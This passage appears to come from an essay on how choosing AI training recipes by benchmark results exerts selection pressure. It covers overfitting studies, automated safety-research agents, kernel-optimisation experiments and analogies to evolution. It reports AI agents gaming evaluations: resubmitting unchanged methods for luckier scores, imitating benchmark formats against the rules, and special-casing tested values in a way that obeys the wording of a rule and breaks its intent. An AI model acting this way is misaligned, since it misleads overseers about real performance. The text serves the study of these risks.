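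*Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports that the mechanism can itself lead to severe overfitting when the test set is small. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of test examples the mechanism needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds. A lab whose teams test recipes separately and then share their results is in much the same position as a participant with several accounts.

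The Ladder also doesn't prevent gains that are real on the test, such as the extra loans a planner gets by leaving out old debts.

### New tests for old benchmarks

In theory, then, years of work on the same benchmarks could have produced a great deal of overfitting. Image recognition was a good place to look for it, because researchers had been tuning their models on the same two sets of test images, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, for almost a decade. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for both by repeating the original procedures as closely as they could, drawing new photographs from the same sources and giving the labellers the same instructions.

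Every model did worse on the new images, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The best ImageNet model's accuracy fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. When a right answer anywhere in the model's top five guesses counted as correct, that model's drop equaled about five years of progress.

This looks like overfitting, but there are other possible causes. Let $L_S$ be a model's error rate on the old test and $L_{S'}$ its error rate on the new one. Let $L_D$ and $L_{D'}$ be its error rates on the much larger pools of images that each test represents. Then

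$$L_S-L_{S'}=(L_S-L_D)+(L_D-L_{D'})+(L_{D'}-L_{S'})$$

The first bracket is the effect of tuning models to the old test. The second is the difference in difficulty between the two pools. The third is the random sampling error in the new test, and this error was too small to explain the losses.

To separate tuning from difficulty, Recht and colleagues compared older models with newer ones. Newer models are the product of more tuning on the same test, so overfitting should have cost them more. In fact it was the older ones that lost more. AlexNet, an early neural network, fell by 12.5 points on ImageNet, while the best model fell by 10.7. Across all the ImageNet models, accuracy on the new test was close to

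$$1.11\times\text{old accuracy}-20.2$$

so each point gained on the old test came with about 1.1 points on the new one. On CIFAR-10 it came with 1.7. The order of the models hardly changed. The researchers could also bring the ImageNet scores almost exactly back to their old level by using only the easiest of the new images, which suggests that the new test was simply a little harder.

This comparison would miss any overfitting that raised every model's score by the same amount, but such overfitting wouldn't affect which model a developer chose.

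Later in 2019, Roelofs and another team compared public and private rankings on Kaggle. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) reports that the public leaderboards predicted the private rankings remarkably well, even though thousands of teams may enter the same contest. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) identifies exceptions in which public and private scores differed widely on average. Even in the Higgs contest, though, a later analysis found that the winner's first place was secure.

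The size of the test probably explains much of this. The ImageNet test that most researchers used has 50,000 images, so chance moves a good model's score by only about 0.2 points. Among 10,000 equally good models, chance would raise the top score by about 0.7 points, while the models that Recht and colleagues tested differed by tens of points. Nearly all the variation therefore came from real differences between the models, so the winner's curse could have had little effect.

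Smaller tests are more vulnerable to overfitting. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) recounts that the organisers of the ARC Prize, an abstract reasoning contest, acknowledged this risk after reporting about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks by 2024. If 10,000 systems that could each solve half of such tasks took the test independently, the luckiest would score about 69%.

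Developers who chose image models by these benchmarks therefore mostly got models that were better at recognizing new images from the same sources, as they wanted. This also shows that years of choosing by results can produce large and lasting changes in what models do.

### Practice for the type of question

New questions of the same type can't reveal that a model has prepared for the type. To measure that, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compared 56 language models on two benchmarks, MMLU, which tests general knowledge by multiple choice, and GSM8K, which consists of school mathematics problems. They fitted each model's accuracy $A$ with

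$$A=g+\alpha\max(0,\log C-c_0)+\ell N$$

where $g$ is the accuracy of guessing, $C$ is the computation used in training, and $c_0$ is the point at which models start to do better than guessing. $N$ is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so $\ell$ is the newer models' lead at equal computation. It was 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

The researchers then gave every model the same extra training, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The newer models' lead fell to half a point on both benchmarks. Older models improved a great deal and newer ones only a little, presumably because the newer ones had already practised on similar questions.

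They checked this by creating such a lead. They trained copies of the older models on the same kinds of tasks, which put the copies 9 points ahead of the originals on MMLU and 22 points ahead on GSM8K. When they then trained both groups further on the tasks, the difference shrank to 0.6 points.

Some developers had put practice material into the training data on purpose. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also count a less direct method as training on the test task: choosing the data mix by its effect on benchmark results, as they say the developers of Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3 did. A developer who compares mixes by MMLU scores will tend to keep one with more multiple-choice material, even if nobody was looking for it. In this way, the research loop affects a model through its training recipe. The study doesn't show how much of the newer models' lead came from such choices and how much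 from practice material added on purpose.

Benchmarks also agree more on how models rank when every model is first tuned on each benchmark's own training data. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, ranked 61 models on 24 benchmarks before and after this tuning. Two benchmarks typically ordered a pair of models the same way about 76% of the time before tuning and about 88% after it (Kendall's $\tau$, which measures agreement between rankings, rose from 0.52 to 0.76). Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

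In *Leaderboard Incentives*, Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026) studied how tuning before testing would affect competition among developers. In their mathematical model, each developer has an AI model of some underlying quality, can pay for extra training aimed at the benchmark, and receives a reward that depends only on its rank. They asked whether the developers can reach an equilibrium, in which no developer would gain by changing only its own effort.

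Under the paper's assumptions, the models in any equilibrium would rank in order of quality. The developer in last place would then be paying for training that did not improve its rank, so it would stop. The developer above it could then stop too without losing its place, and so on up to the top. The only possible equilibrium is therefore one in which nobody tailors a model to the benchmark. It exists only if, for every rank $r$ below the first,

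$$c(e_r)\ \ge\ R_{r-1}-R_r$$

Here $e_r$ is the extra training that the model in place $r$ would need to overtake the one above it, $c$ is the cost of that training, and $R_r$ is the reward for place $r$. If overtaking is cheap anywhere on the leaderboard, somebody will do it, and the competition never settles. Chen, Zhang and Hardt conclude that this is generally true of current benchmarks.

Tuning before testing changes this because scores level off as training continues. Once the evaluator has tuned every model, a developer must do far more extra training to move up a place. In a case study with five sizes of Qwen2.5 model on Winogrande, a test of commonsense reasoning, 18 steps of extra training would have been enough to change the ranking. After the evaluator had given each model 3,000 steps, it would have taken 384,668, though this is a rough estimate from extending fitted curves far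 beyond the data. With enough prior tuning, no developer has a reason to tailor. The analysis assumes that scores contain no noise and that developers know the quality of one another's models.

A lab could apply this remedy to its own recipes by tuning a throwaway copy of each process-supervised model on the same benchmark-like tasks, comparing the copies, and shipping the untuned original of the winner. A recipe would then gain little from having prepared its model for the benchmark's format. The planner that leaves out old debts might also lose its advantage, if the tuning taught every copy to leave them out too. However, the comparison would measure how well each model adapts to tuning, so the lab would learn less about how well the untuned model it ships will work.

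### A direct test with automated researchers

The study by Chen, Wen and Kirchner more closely resembles a developer choosing recipes, because AI agents chose the methods and the team recorded every attempt. The agents, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, each looked for training methods that would correct one of ten failures in a small language model, such as deception, jailbreaks or sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs). Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. For each attempt, an agent proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour, received its scores and shared them with the other four.

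A monitoring model read each method's code beforehand and blocked any that used benchmark data or copied a stronger model's answers. The scores were meant to affect the trained model only through the agents' choice of method, which makes this an unusually clean example of a research loop. But the agents knew which benchmarks they were trying to improve on and got a hint about what would help on each, so some of their gains must have come from good design rather than selection. When the team stopped the agents on the sycophancy task from seeing one another's results, the share of the gap they closed fell from 23.3% to 17.1%. This suggests that feedback mattered, though each figure comes from a single run.

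The team used three separate measures of safety. The agents tried to raise, or "hill-climb", their scores on three to five benchmarks per failure. For each benchmark the team calculated

$$\text{share of gap closed}=\frac{\text{score}-\text{baseline}}{1-\text{baseline}}$$

where the baseline is the untrained model's score and 1 is a perfect score. It combined the shares with a geometric mean, so that a method could not win by doing well on only some of them. Closing 80%, 80% and 10% of three gaps gives 40%, and leaving any benchmark at its baseline gives zero. The second measure was a held-out benchmark that the agents never saw. The last was an audit with Petri, a tool in which an AI model invents new situations to bring out the failure and a judge scores the worst behaviour in each conversation.

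The agents proposed 1,601 methods in total, between 44 and 216 for each failure. Picking the winner for a given failure takes between 5.5 and 7.8 bits. The winners closed between 26% (for sycophancy) and 96% (for a set of reward hacking tests) of the gap.

The top method for each of the ten failures beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmarks. If the methods had no effect and each had an even chance of scoring higher, this would happen about once in a thousand tries. The audits also found improvement on almost every failure. Because the team had used held-out scores to decide which of the leading methods to audit, the audit was the only test of those methods that hadn't influenced any choice.

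It is harder to tell how much of the gain carried over, because the team plots the held-out scores for the ten main searches without printing their values. The team does give exact figures for an extra search on prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions hidden in the material it is reading. The agents in this search saw scores from only one benchmark.

| Benchmark | Share of gap closed | Drop from the climbed score (points) |
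|---|---|---|
| Open Prompt Injection (climbed) | 70.9% | |
| InjecAgent (unseen) | 69.4% | 1.5 |
| Tensor Trust, hijacking (unseen) | 2.0% | 68.9 |
| Tensor Trust, extraction (unseen) | −11.9% | 82.8 |

Chen, Wen and Kirchner emphasize the two failures, but the success on InjecAgent matters too, because InjecAgent was the held-out benchmark in the main search on prompt injection. A method that had no effect on one of the other tests and made the model worse on another would have easily passed the held-out check. Ten successes out of ten, each on a single held-out benchmark, are therefore weaker evidence of broad improvement than they seem.

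A larger experiment on jailbreaks gave a clearer result. Three teams of eight agents each optimized for a different benchmark, and the median agent's best method closed 69.3%, 24.2% and 79.2% of the gap on them. The researchers then tested each team's winning method on three benchmarks its agents had not seen. On average, the resulting models scored within 0.03 of the untrained model, on a scale from 0 to 1. The methods had improved the models at one kind of jailbreak test without making them generally harder to jailbreak. This differs from adaptive overfitting, which new questions from the same source would reveal, because the unseen benchmarks came from different sources.

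Even when the agents raised scores on several benchmarks, the last gains may have added little. The team audited four methods from different points on the deception leaderboard, using a scale on which 10 is the worst. The untrained model scored 7.5, a method near the middle of the leaderboard 5.4, and the top method 5.7. For prompt injection, the scores were 8.7, 2.5 and 2.1. The team offers several explanations, including that nothing more could be learned from the benchmarks and that such small models could not get much safer. It couldn't tell which was right because it audited only four methods for each of the two failures.

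Luck accounts for part of the winning scores. When comparing the agents' results with ideas from 28 human researchers, the team warns that each winner was the best of roughly 150 scored methods, so its score is "biased upwards by taking a maximum over noisy evaluations". The results on the held-out benchmarks don't have this bias, because the team chose the winners by their scores on the climbed benchmarks.

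Some agents tried to exploit the noise. The team confirmed cheating in 39 of the 1,601 cases. In 26 of those, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. One called it "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Only one re-run reached the top three on its leaderboard, and none won. The Ladder would discourage the practice because a re-run would change the leaderboard only if it beat the best score by a clear margin. In ten cases, agents built training data that imitated a benchmark's format, a form of training on the test task that the rules forbade.

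The searches selected for scores on safety benchmarks, not for success at a task, and none of them used process supervision. Most of the methods trained the model on example answers or on preferences between pairs of answers. So the study can't show whether choosing recipes by results would undo what MONA achieves. It does show that agents with access to results can change a model's behaviour substantially by choosing how to train it, even when the training never uses the benchmarks.

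### A real gain on the wrong measure

When a gain survives on fresh data, the pressure towards the metric has improved the model's performance on it. This supports the premise, in the argument against choosing by results, that the model's dependence on results is strong enough to matter. It doesn't test the premise that the dependence favours behaviour an overseer would reject, because a fresh test with the same scoring rule has the same faults as the old one.

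The automated researchers had this problem in a second set of experiments, in which they tried to correct ten failures at once in two larger models. They scored each method with Petri audits, and the team rejected any method that made the model refuse harmless requests more often. On the smaller model, with 32 billion parameters, the highest-scoring method reached 48.0 and the best accepted one 21.6. The rejected method was safer on nine of the ten measures, but it made the model refuse too much. Of the 73 rejections in that run, 69 were at least partly for this reason. A developer choosing by audit score alone would have kept the model that refused too much, and more audits of the same kind would have confirmed its score.

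The winning methods in both runs passed the check on refusals by 0.001 points or less on a ten-point scale. Such narrow margins are expected if refusing more raises the score and the search keeps the highest-scoring method that passes. The check worked because the team had guessed beforehand that refusing would be the easiest way to look safe. The team would have had no check for a trick it hadn't anticipated.

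Something similar happened to instruction following, which the team did measure in the main experiments. Each method had to preserve this ability, but the test was so small that a method would reliably fail only if the score dropped by more than about 11 to 13 points. All ten winning methods lowered the score, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. Any one of these drops could be chance, but all ten together probably aren't. Anthropic adds in its summary of the study that the accepted methods may have harmed important abilities that nobody measured, and that some failures are too rare or too recent to have a benchmark.

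A real gain on a metric can also disappear where the developers need it. In an earlier experiment, Claude agents looked for ways to train a strong model using a weaker model as its teacher. They were measured by how much of the gap the strong model closed to one trained on correct answers. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 97% of the gap, compared with 23% for two researchers who spent seven days tuning existing methods. According to The Decoder, the effect vanished when the company tried the winning method on its production models.

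*Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a theoretical analysis, shows that keeping individual questions secret does not solve this problem. If an evaluator's known tasks leave out some of what matters to society, no fixed, published set of those tasks can guarantee that developers will build the model that serves society best. Drawing tasks at random from a private collection helps, because developers who can't predict the test have to prepare more broadly. But each round reveals some of the tasks. If there are 10,000 possible tasks and each round reveals 100, the paper's upper bound on how far a developer's choice can fall short reaches 9% of its maximum after ten rounds and 50% after a hundred. The evaluator can recover only by continuing to find new tasks that matter.

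The lab that picked version 37 for its earnings could test the planner on a thousand new businesses, using banks the planner has never dealt with. If the earnings hold up, the lab can rule out luck and special preparation for the old banks. But the planner will still be leaving out old debts, and every extra loan will raise its score on the new test.

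## Comparison with evolution by natural selection

Natural selection also keeps whatever does well. Organisms that leave more surviving offspring pass on more copies of their genes, and over enough generations this produced brains that learn, plan and want things. AI researchers often cite evolution as a warning about training, because what people want differs from what selection favoured.

A search for systems that score well may find one that pursues goals of its own, and those goals only had to correlate with high scores during the search. Evan Hubinger and colleagues make this argument in their 2019 paper *Risks from Learned Optimization*, and Eliezer Yudkowsky has made it many times. Humans are the main example. Selection favoured reproductive success, but people came to value happiness, love and the taste of food, according to the wiki article *Evolution*. People eat candy for its taste,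 for instance, even when it doesn't help them reproduce.

*The Evolution Argument Sucks* reduces the argument to three steps: evolution is like the loss function on which developers train a model, humans don't want to minimize that loss, and so AIs won't want to minimize theirs. The post objects that evolution isn't a person and has no goals, though it accepts that describing evolution as a loss function avoids this problem. A more serious weakness is that humans are a single example, which shows that a system can end up not wanting to minimize its loss, but not how often to expect this.

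The parallel is closer for process supervision than for ordinary training. During a lifetime, a brain learns from innate rewards such as sweetness and pain, not from the number of descendants the person leaves. But sugar tastes good because ancestors who liked it tended to leave more descendants. Likewise, the loan planner learns only from approval, while the lab picks the overseer's instructions by earnings. So, given enough selection, choosing among learners by results can shape behaviour deeply even when they don't learn from those results.

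The example also suggests that version 37's planner would probably prefer short applications, which happened to bring in money during the test, rather than want money itself. If a bank began paying a bonus for full disclosure, a planner that wanted money would start listing old debts, but one that preferred short applications would keep leaving them out.

### Selecting a genome and training a brain

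Steven Byrnes's *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021) argues that AI development has a different structure from evolution. Natural selection produced the brain's learning algorithm from scratch, whereas engineers write learning algorithms themselves. Byrnes compares the genome to the code for training an agent, learning within a lifetime to the training run, and the adult to the trained agent, with engineers in the role of evolution.

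Computing time is one of Byrnes's main reasons for doubting that automated search will invent a learning algorithm. Automated search suits algorithms that are quick to run and too complicated to write by hand, such as image classifiers. Learning algorithms rest on fairly simple principles and can take a supercomputer weeks to run. If each trial took weeks or months, programmers would study each result, form a hypothesis and run small tests rather than wait through thousands of blind trials. An outer search that slow would have "only dozens of bits of information" to work with, enough to tune the settings of a human design but not to invent a new one. Byrnes considers it entirely plausible that developers will tune settings this way.

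Quintin Pope's *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) argues against the prediction, which some people base on human history, that AI systems will suddenly become far more capable while the methods for keeping them safe stop working. Pope assumes that a brain makes two updates a second, or about 1.2 billion over a 20-year generation. In most animals, death then erases everything learned, and selection makes one slight change to the balance of genes. Humans pass on some of what they learn through culture. Even if only one part in 10,000 survives each generation, culture advances about 100,000 times faster than genes do. The jump in human abilities therefore came from ending an enormous waste of learning, and Pope thinks AI developers don't waste effort on that scale. Pope doubts that OpenAI used as much computing to tune the design of GPT-4 as it did for the final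 training run.

Both objections are persuasive about training but less so about the research loop, which has the two-level structure that Pope says training lacks. A lab starts each trial model from the same point, trains it for many steps, scores it and usually discards it. The trials for SmolLM3 used over half as much compute as its final run, which fits Pope's guess about GPT-4 but isn't negligible. Pope also calls the mismatch between human values and reproductive success an easily predicted consequence of selecting learners this way. If that is right, a lab that picks approval-trained planners by their earnings should expect planners that don't care about earnings but have habits that raised earnings.

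### Recipes as genomes

| In evolution | In the research loop | Where the match is weakest |
|---|---|---|
| Genome | Recipe | People write most of a recipe on purpose |
| Learning within a lifetime | Training run | The overseer can change what it approves of partway through |
| Reproductive success | Benchmark score | Developers choose the benchmark and can replace it |
| Environment | Developer | Developers have preferences and can read the recipe |

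The last row fits worst, because a developer resembles a breeder more than a climate. Darwin wrote that a breeder who selects for one peculiarity "will almost certainly modify unintentionally other parts of the structure", a line quoted in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026).

Developers are only part of the environment that selects AI systems. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) points out that customers also select when they give the next job to whichever instance of a model completed the last one. An automated scorer that checks only whether a task got done selects too, and it rewards completion even when a person would have objected. *The Selfish Machine* describes Dan Hendrycks's argument that competition among companies and militaries already puts AI systems under natural selection. A lab that uses process supervision and refuses to choose recipes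 by results could therefore lose business to one that does choose by results.

Variation also arises differently, because mutations occur regardless of whether they would help, while developers mostly try changes they have some reason to expect will work. Developers therefore waste fewer trials but may leave large parts of the space of possible recipes untried. A strange recipe that exploits a loophole is less likely to turn up if nobody would think of writing it.

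A lab can copy a training recipe perfectly, which makes heredity more exact than in natural selection. It can also combine the data mix from one trial with the overseer's prompt from another, much as sexual reproduction combines genes from two parents. But heredity is less reliable in another way, because a recipe only describes how to train a model. Two runs of the same recipe with different random seeds may differ in the habit that made the first run win, as identical twins can differ in temperament.

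The number of generations matters more than either. In a simple model of asexual reproduction, suppose one individual in 128 carries a variant that gives it 1.3 times as many offspring as the others. The ratio of carriers to non-carriers grows by a factor of 1.3 each generation, so in a large population carriers make up half the total after about 19 generations. A planner with a hidden behaviour that makes it 1.3 times as likely to be the top earner among 128 has about a 1% chance of winning one round, and if the lab stops there, the advantage doesn't compound.

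Population size affects whether such a variant survives long enough to spread. In small populations, chance often eliminates a slightly helpful gene or spreads a slightly harmful one, which biologists call genetic drift. A lab that keeps only one winner from each round faces an extreme form of drift, because every other recipe's lineage ends there unless somebody remembers its good ideas.

### Bits per generation

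Natural selection has the same kind of upper limit as a choice among recipes. If each couple has eight children and two survive to have children of their own, the survival rate is one in four, which allows at most 2 bits of selection per generation. Much of that is lost because survival depends partly on luck.

David MacKay's textbook *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms* (2003) calculates how much information a population can gain through selection. In MacKay's model, the population doubles each generation and only the fitter half survives. With mutation alone, it gains about one bit per generation. With sexual reproduction, it can gain roughly the square root of the genome's length in bits, because helpful genes that arose in different individuals can end up in the same descendant. For a genome with 100 million bits that matter, this is on the order of 10,000 bits per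 generation.

Even at the lower rate of one bit per generation, selection would have supplied about 250,000 bits over the roughly 250,000 generations since the human lineage split from that of chimpanzees. A lab that chose among 128 recipes in every round, at 7 bits a round, would need about 36,000 rounds to match that, or nearly 700 years at one round a week. The "dozens of bits" in Byrnes's estimate correspond to fewer than 15 rounds.

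Automation could greatly shorten this. In the automated searches for safety methods by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, training took about half an hour per attempt. A lab running 128 such attempts at once, around the clock, would finish 36,000 rounds in about two years. It would need a steady supply of recipes that differed in useful ways, and the results would apply to small models.

I think the comparison is reassuring about new abilities and much less so about existing ones. Natural selection needed its bits to build brains, whereas a lab begins with a capable model already trained on a vast amount of human writing, including plenty about how people hide debts. Bringing out one habit over another may take very few bits. For example, whether to include the line favouring concise applications in the overseer's instructions is a single yes-or-no choice, and training then brings out whichever habit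 that choice favours.

### Selection by someone who understands the test

Developers also have foresight, so they can reject a recipe that scores well for a bad reason, which natural selection never does. But they can see what a test rewards and aim for it, so their trials raise scores more effectively than random changes would.

Gallego (2026), in *Gaming Without an Attacker*, ran an experiment in which the proposals came from three AI models that understood the test: Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5. The models tried to speed up kernels, which are small programs that run on a graphics chip, in 22 tasks from scientific computing and cryptography. In each round, a model saw the task description, the current program and detailed measurements, and proposed a revision. The loop kept the revision only if it scored higher on the test settings, with a score of zero for any wrong answer.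 After 10 to 15 rounds, Gallego ran the surviving program on a setting not used in the search, such as a new problem size. No prompt told the models to exploit the test.

Of 65 searches, 53 ended with a program at least 5% better than the starting one on the test settings. In 16 of those (30%), the gain did not carry over to new settings. Gallego traced nine of these failures to programs tuned for the tested cases at the expense of others. Two programs gave wrong answers outside the test settings, and three used strategies that suited only the test data or sizes. The remaining two failures were harmless, because performance in the new setting was already at about the hardware's limit.

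In one cryptography task, every test used polynomials of degree 2. Opus added a special path for that degree, which made the program about eight times as fast in testing, but on polynomials of degree 3 it ran at 0.90 times its original speed. The task description forbade hardcoding such values. The program complied with the wording by reading the degree at startup and branching on it. A random mutation would hardly ever produce that branch, so in this case Opus's understanding made the outcome pressure stronger.

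A reviewer could have caught this program by searching the code for branches on the tested values. That search would have missed a much larger slowdown in another task, where Opus rewrote a shared routine without adding a branch. The rewrite doubled the program's speed in the tested mode and cut it to a third in an untested one. Opus never mentioned the untested mode in its reasoning over ten rounds, so reading that reasoning wouldn't have revealed the slowdown either.

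Gallego repeated three of Opus's searches. One produced nearly the same slowdown on degree 3 through different code, one earlier gain disappeared, and the harmless case came out as before. Three repetitions are few, but they suggest that the pressure can favour a particular kind of program even when the details vary, just as separate lineages of animals have evolved similar wings.

Gallego also worked out how little feedback is enough to mislead. Suppose a proposer learns $k$ bits from tests on $N$ settings drawn at random, and scores can vary over a range $B$. With probability $1-\beta$, the winner's measured score exceeds its true average by no more than

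$$B\sqrt{\frac{(k+1)\ln 2+\ln(1/\beta)}{2N}}$$

A rule that only keeps the better program reveals one bit per round. After ten rounds on three settings, the 95% margin is 1.33 times the entire range of scores, so the test guarantees nothing. Reducing the margin to a tenth of the range would take about 530 settings. The models in the experiment received exact measurements, which could carry up to 1,920 bits in ten rounds, so the same margin would require about 67,000 settings.

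The experiment selected programs, not recipes. A program can check directly which setting it is running on, whereas a recipe affects the test only through the model it trains. In a process-supervised system, any trick would also have to get past the overseer, who must approve each step. The 30% therefore doesn't estimate how often a chosen recipe would fail on new tasks. It is a rough figure even for kernels, because it comes from one type of chip and one search per pairing of task and model. Most of the gains were real, and some programs ran many times faster on settings very different from the tests.

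The loophole in the loans would behave differently again, because leaving out debts works outside the test as well. What carries over is the effect of foresight on behaviour that reviewers can't recognize. Suppose an informed search multiplies the odds that a kept recipe has some hidden behaviour by $g$, compared with a blind search, and reviewers reject a share $v$ of the recipes that have it and none of the others. The odds then change by a factor of

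$$g(1-v)$$

If $g$ is 4, reviewers have to catch more than three quarters of the cases for foresight to reduce the pressure overall. $v$ may be close to 1 for an open grab for power, but close to 0 for the missing debts, which the overseer had already overlooked. Developers' understanding should therefore weaken selection for behaviour they can recognize and strengthen it for the rest.

### Why traits spread

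Biologists have a general formula for how selection changes a trait, and researchers have recently started applying it to AI training. Let $s$ be how much of the trait each member of a population has, and let $w$ be how many times as common that member becomes. The Price equation gives the change in the average level of the trait, $T$:

$$\Delta T=\mathrm{Cov}(w,s)+\mathbb{E}(w\,\Delta s)$$

The first term, selection, is positive when members with more of the trait become more common, whether or not the trait is the reason. The second term, transmission, covers any change in the trait between a member and its copy.

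Soubki and colleagues derived the equation for reinforcement learning by treating a model's possible responses as the population. They call a trait a hitchhiker if training changes it even though the reward doesn't target it. In a toy version with 512 prompts and 16 possible responses to each, they rewarded quality and varied how strongly an unrewarded trait correlated with it. The trait spread when the correlation was positive and declined when it was negative. The trait never appeared if no response had it at the start.

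They then trained a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt included a suggested answer, and the reward depended only on whether the model answered correctly. The team varied the share of correct suggestions during training from 10% to 90% and measured how readily the model followed wrong ones. Their estimates from the Price equation closely tracked the changes they measured.

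*Beam Model Technical Report* describes a related forecast on a larger scale. The model's developers predicted how each behaviour would change during reinforcement learning from how common it was beforehand and how much advantage it had under the reward. They also found that reward rises in proportion to how much it varies among a model's attempts at the same task. With one constant fitted to a single run, their predictions correlated at 0.79 with the actual gains across 318 runs.

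Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, so that developers can find the causes of misaligned traits. *Physics of RL* examines one such pressure in a toy model, in which more varied training makes reward seeking more likely. Training can strengthen a habit of working out what the grader wants on every task, but it strengthens a habit that helps with only one type of task when that type comes up.

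The Price equation applies to the research loop. Suppose a lab tests four planners that leave out old debts in 2%, 4%, 4% and 10% of applications, an average of 5%, and the one at 10% earns the most. If the lab keeps only that planner, $w$ is 4 for it and 0 for the others, so the selection term is $10-5=5$ percentage points. The lab then uses the winning recipe to train a new model, which leaves out debts in 7% of applications because part of the first model's omission rate came from its random seed. The transmission term is $7-10=-3$ points, and the total change is $5-3=2$ points.

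The equation's fit doesn't show that the pressure is strong, because the equation holds for any process that makes some members of a population more common than others. *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (2025) calls the equation's expanded form tautologically true. The strength of the pressure depends on the values in the equation. Reinforcement learning reweights responses at every update, often thousands of times, while a lab may choose a recipe ten times. Beam's result about variation should roughly carry over, since a search among recipes that all score the same can't improve anything.

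The prediction about variety might also apply to choosing training recipes. A lab that chooses recipes by one benchmark may end up with a model that is good at that benchmark. If the lab uses 20 benchmarks, narrow tricks matter less, and selection favours whatever raises all the scores. Usually that will be general ability, but it could also be a tendency to notice tests and try to do well on them. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as one of a family of motivations that selection can favour, and says it is far from certain that any of them will arise. Training on approval would tend to encourage approval-seeking, which helps on a benchmark only if the benchmark rewards behaviour similar to what earns approval.

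### When a model helps make its successor

In the process described so far, only the recipe passes from one round to the next. Inheritance works similarly in most animals, whose offspring inherit their parents' genes but not what their parents learned. *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* distinguishes methods that use an inner loop of learning only to assess fitness from methods that also pass on what the inner loop learned. AI developers increasingly use methods that pass on what was learned.

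One route is training data. *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (Lambert, 2026) describes how developers refine a model over many rounds, using fresh model responses scored by a reward model or an AI judge. In a newer method, they train specialist models for different subjects and then train a single student to match them all. Lambert lists DeepSeek V4 and the latest GPT models among those made this way. If a lab kept a specialist because of its results, the student would learn directly from that specialist's behaviour, including habits that the recipe doesn't mention.

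Pope considers this riskier than AI systems improving architectures or settings, because current models get their values and goals mostly from data. Pope still thinks the risk is manageable, since training on an action mainly makes similar actions more likely in similar situations. But that effect is a problem for the loan planner, because if the lab trains the next planner on version 37's approved plans, the new planner will learn to leave out old debts even if the lab has since deleted the line about concise applications.

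A simple model shows what this kind of inheritance does to weak selection. In the earlier example with 128 recipes, choosing by results raised the omission rate from 5% to about 5.5%. Let $x_t$ be the excess over 5% in generation $t$, let $h$ be the share of that excess that a successor picks up from its predecessor's data, and let $d$ be the half-point that each new choice adds. Then

$$x_{t+1}=h\,x_t+d$$

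and for $h$ below 1 the excess settles at $d/(1-h)$. With no inheritance, it stays at half a point however many generations there are. With $h=0.9$ it approaches 5 points, so the planner leaves out debts in about 10% of applications. With $h=1$ it grows by half a point every generation and never settles. This assumes that each generation's recipes vary as much as the last one's did, and that nobody notices the trend. The value of $h$ would depend on how much of the successor's training came from the older model, and an overseer who learned to spot the omission could cut it sharply.

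Inheritance therefore makes the small number of bits per round much less reassuring. It also restores some of the escalation that process supervision was meant to prevent, because each generation can start from the habits that improved benchmark results in the last.

A model can also pass on its standards. If version 37's planner becomes the judge that approves the next planner's steps, it may rate applications like its own highly. In this mapping, one generation would then determine part of the next generation's innate rewards.

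Models also help write recipes. Hobbhahn (2026), in *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate*, cites Anthropic's figure that Claude leads 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February 2026. Some of Byrnes's engineers are now models that earlier rounds of selection produced. Such a model affects which variations get tried as well as which ones survive, and unlike a gene, it can understand the process.

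MONA could in principle cover this work too. An overseer would rate each proposed recipe before anyone trained on it, and the research model would never be rewarded for its successor's scores. Training would then give it no incentive to plant anything in the successor for later benefit. DataChef's training came fairly close to this. But if a lab trains its research model on whether the successors' benchmark scores went up, those scores shape the research model's weights through ordinary outcome supervision, even if every successor learns only from approval.

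In November 2026, Apollo Research announced a first attempt to look for deliberate interference. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a plan for six Apollo staff to spend four months inside OpenAI, investigating, among other things, whether models try to subvert their successors' alignment. A habit such as leaving out old debts could pass from one model to the next without any model interfering deliberately. Finding it would require comparing the generations on that habit, including the models the lab decided not to keep.

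## Choosing by a measure compared with training on it

A lab with a test for missing debts could use it in two ways. It could train a planner, then run the test and discard the planner if it failed. Or it could include the test in the training objective and update the planner until it passed. Matt MacDermott's *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one* (2025) argues that the first use is a good idea, that the second is doomed, and that it's a mistake to see the first as a gentler version of the second. If MacDermott is right, choosing recipes by results may also be less dangerous than it looks.

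### Rejecting models and training them to pass

MacDermott imagines a lab with a list of training ideas, 10% of which produce an aligned model, meaning one whose aims match its developers' intentions. The lab has a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned models fail. But the test is easy to get around, because every misaligned model that fails has nearly the same weights as some misaligned model that passes.

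Suppose the lab picks ideas at random, trains a model with each, and discards those that fail. Out of 100 models, 10 are aligned, and 9 of those pass. Of the 90 misaligned models, 9 also pass. A model that passes therefore has a 50% chance of being aligned, five times the base rate. Since 18% of models pass, the lab trains between five and six models on average for each one that passes.

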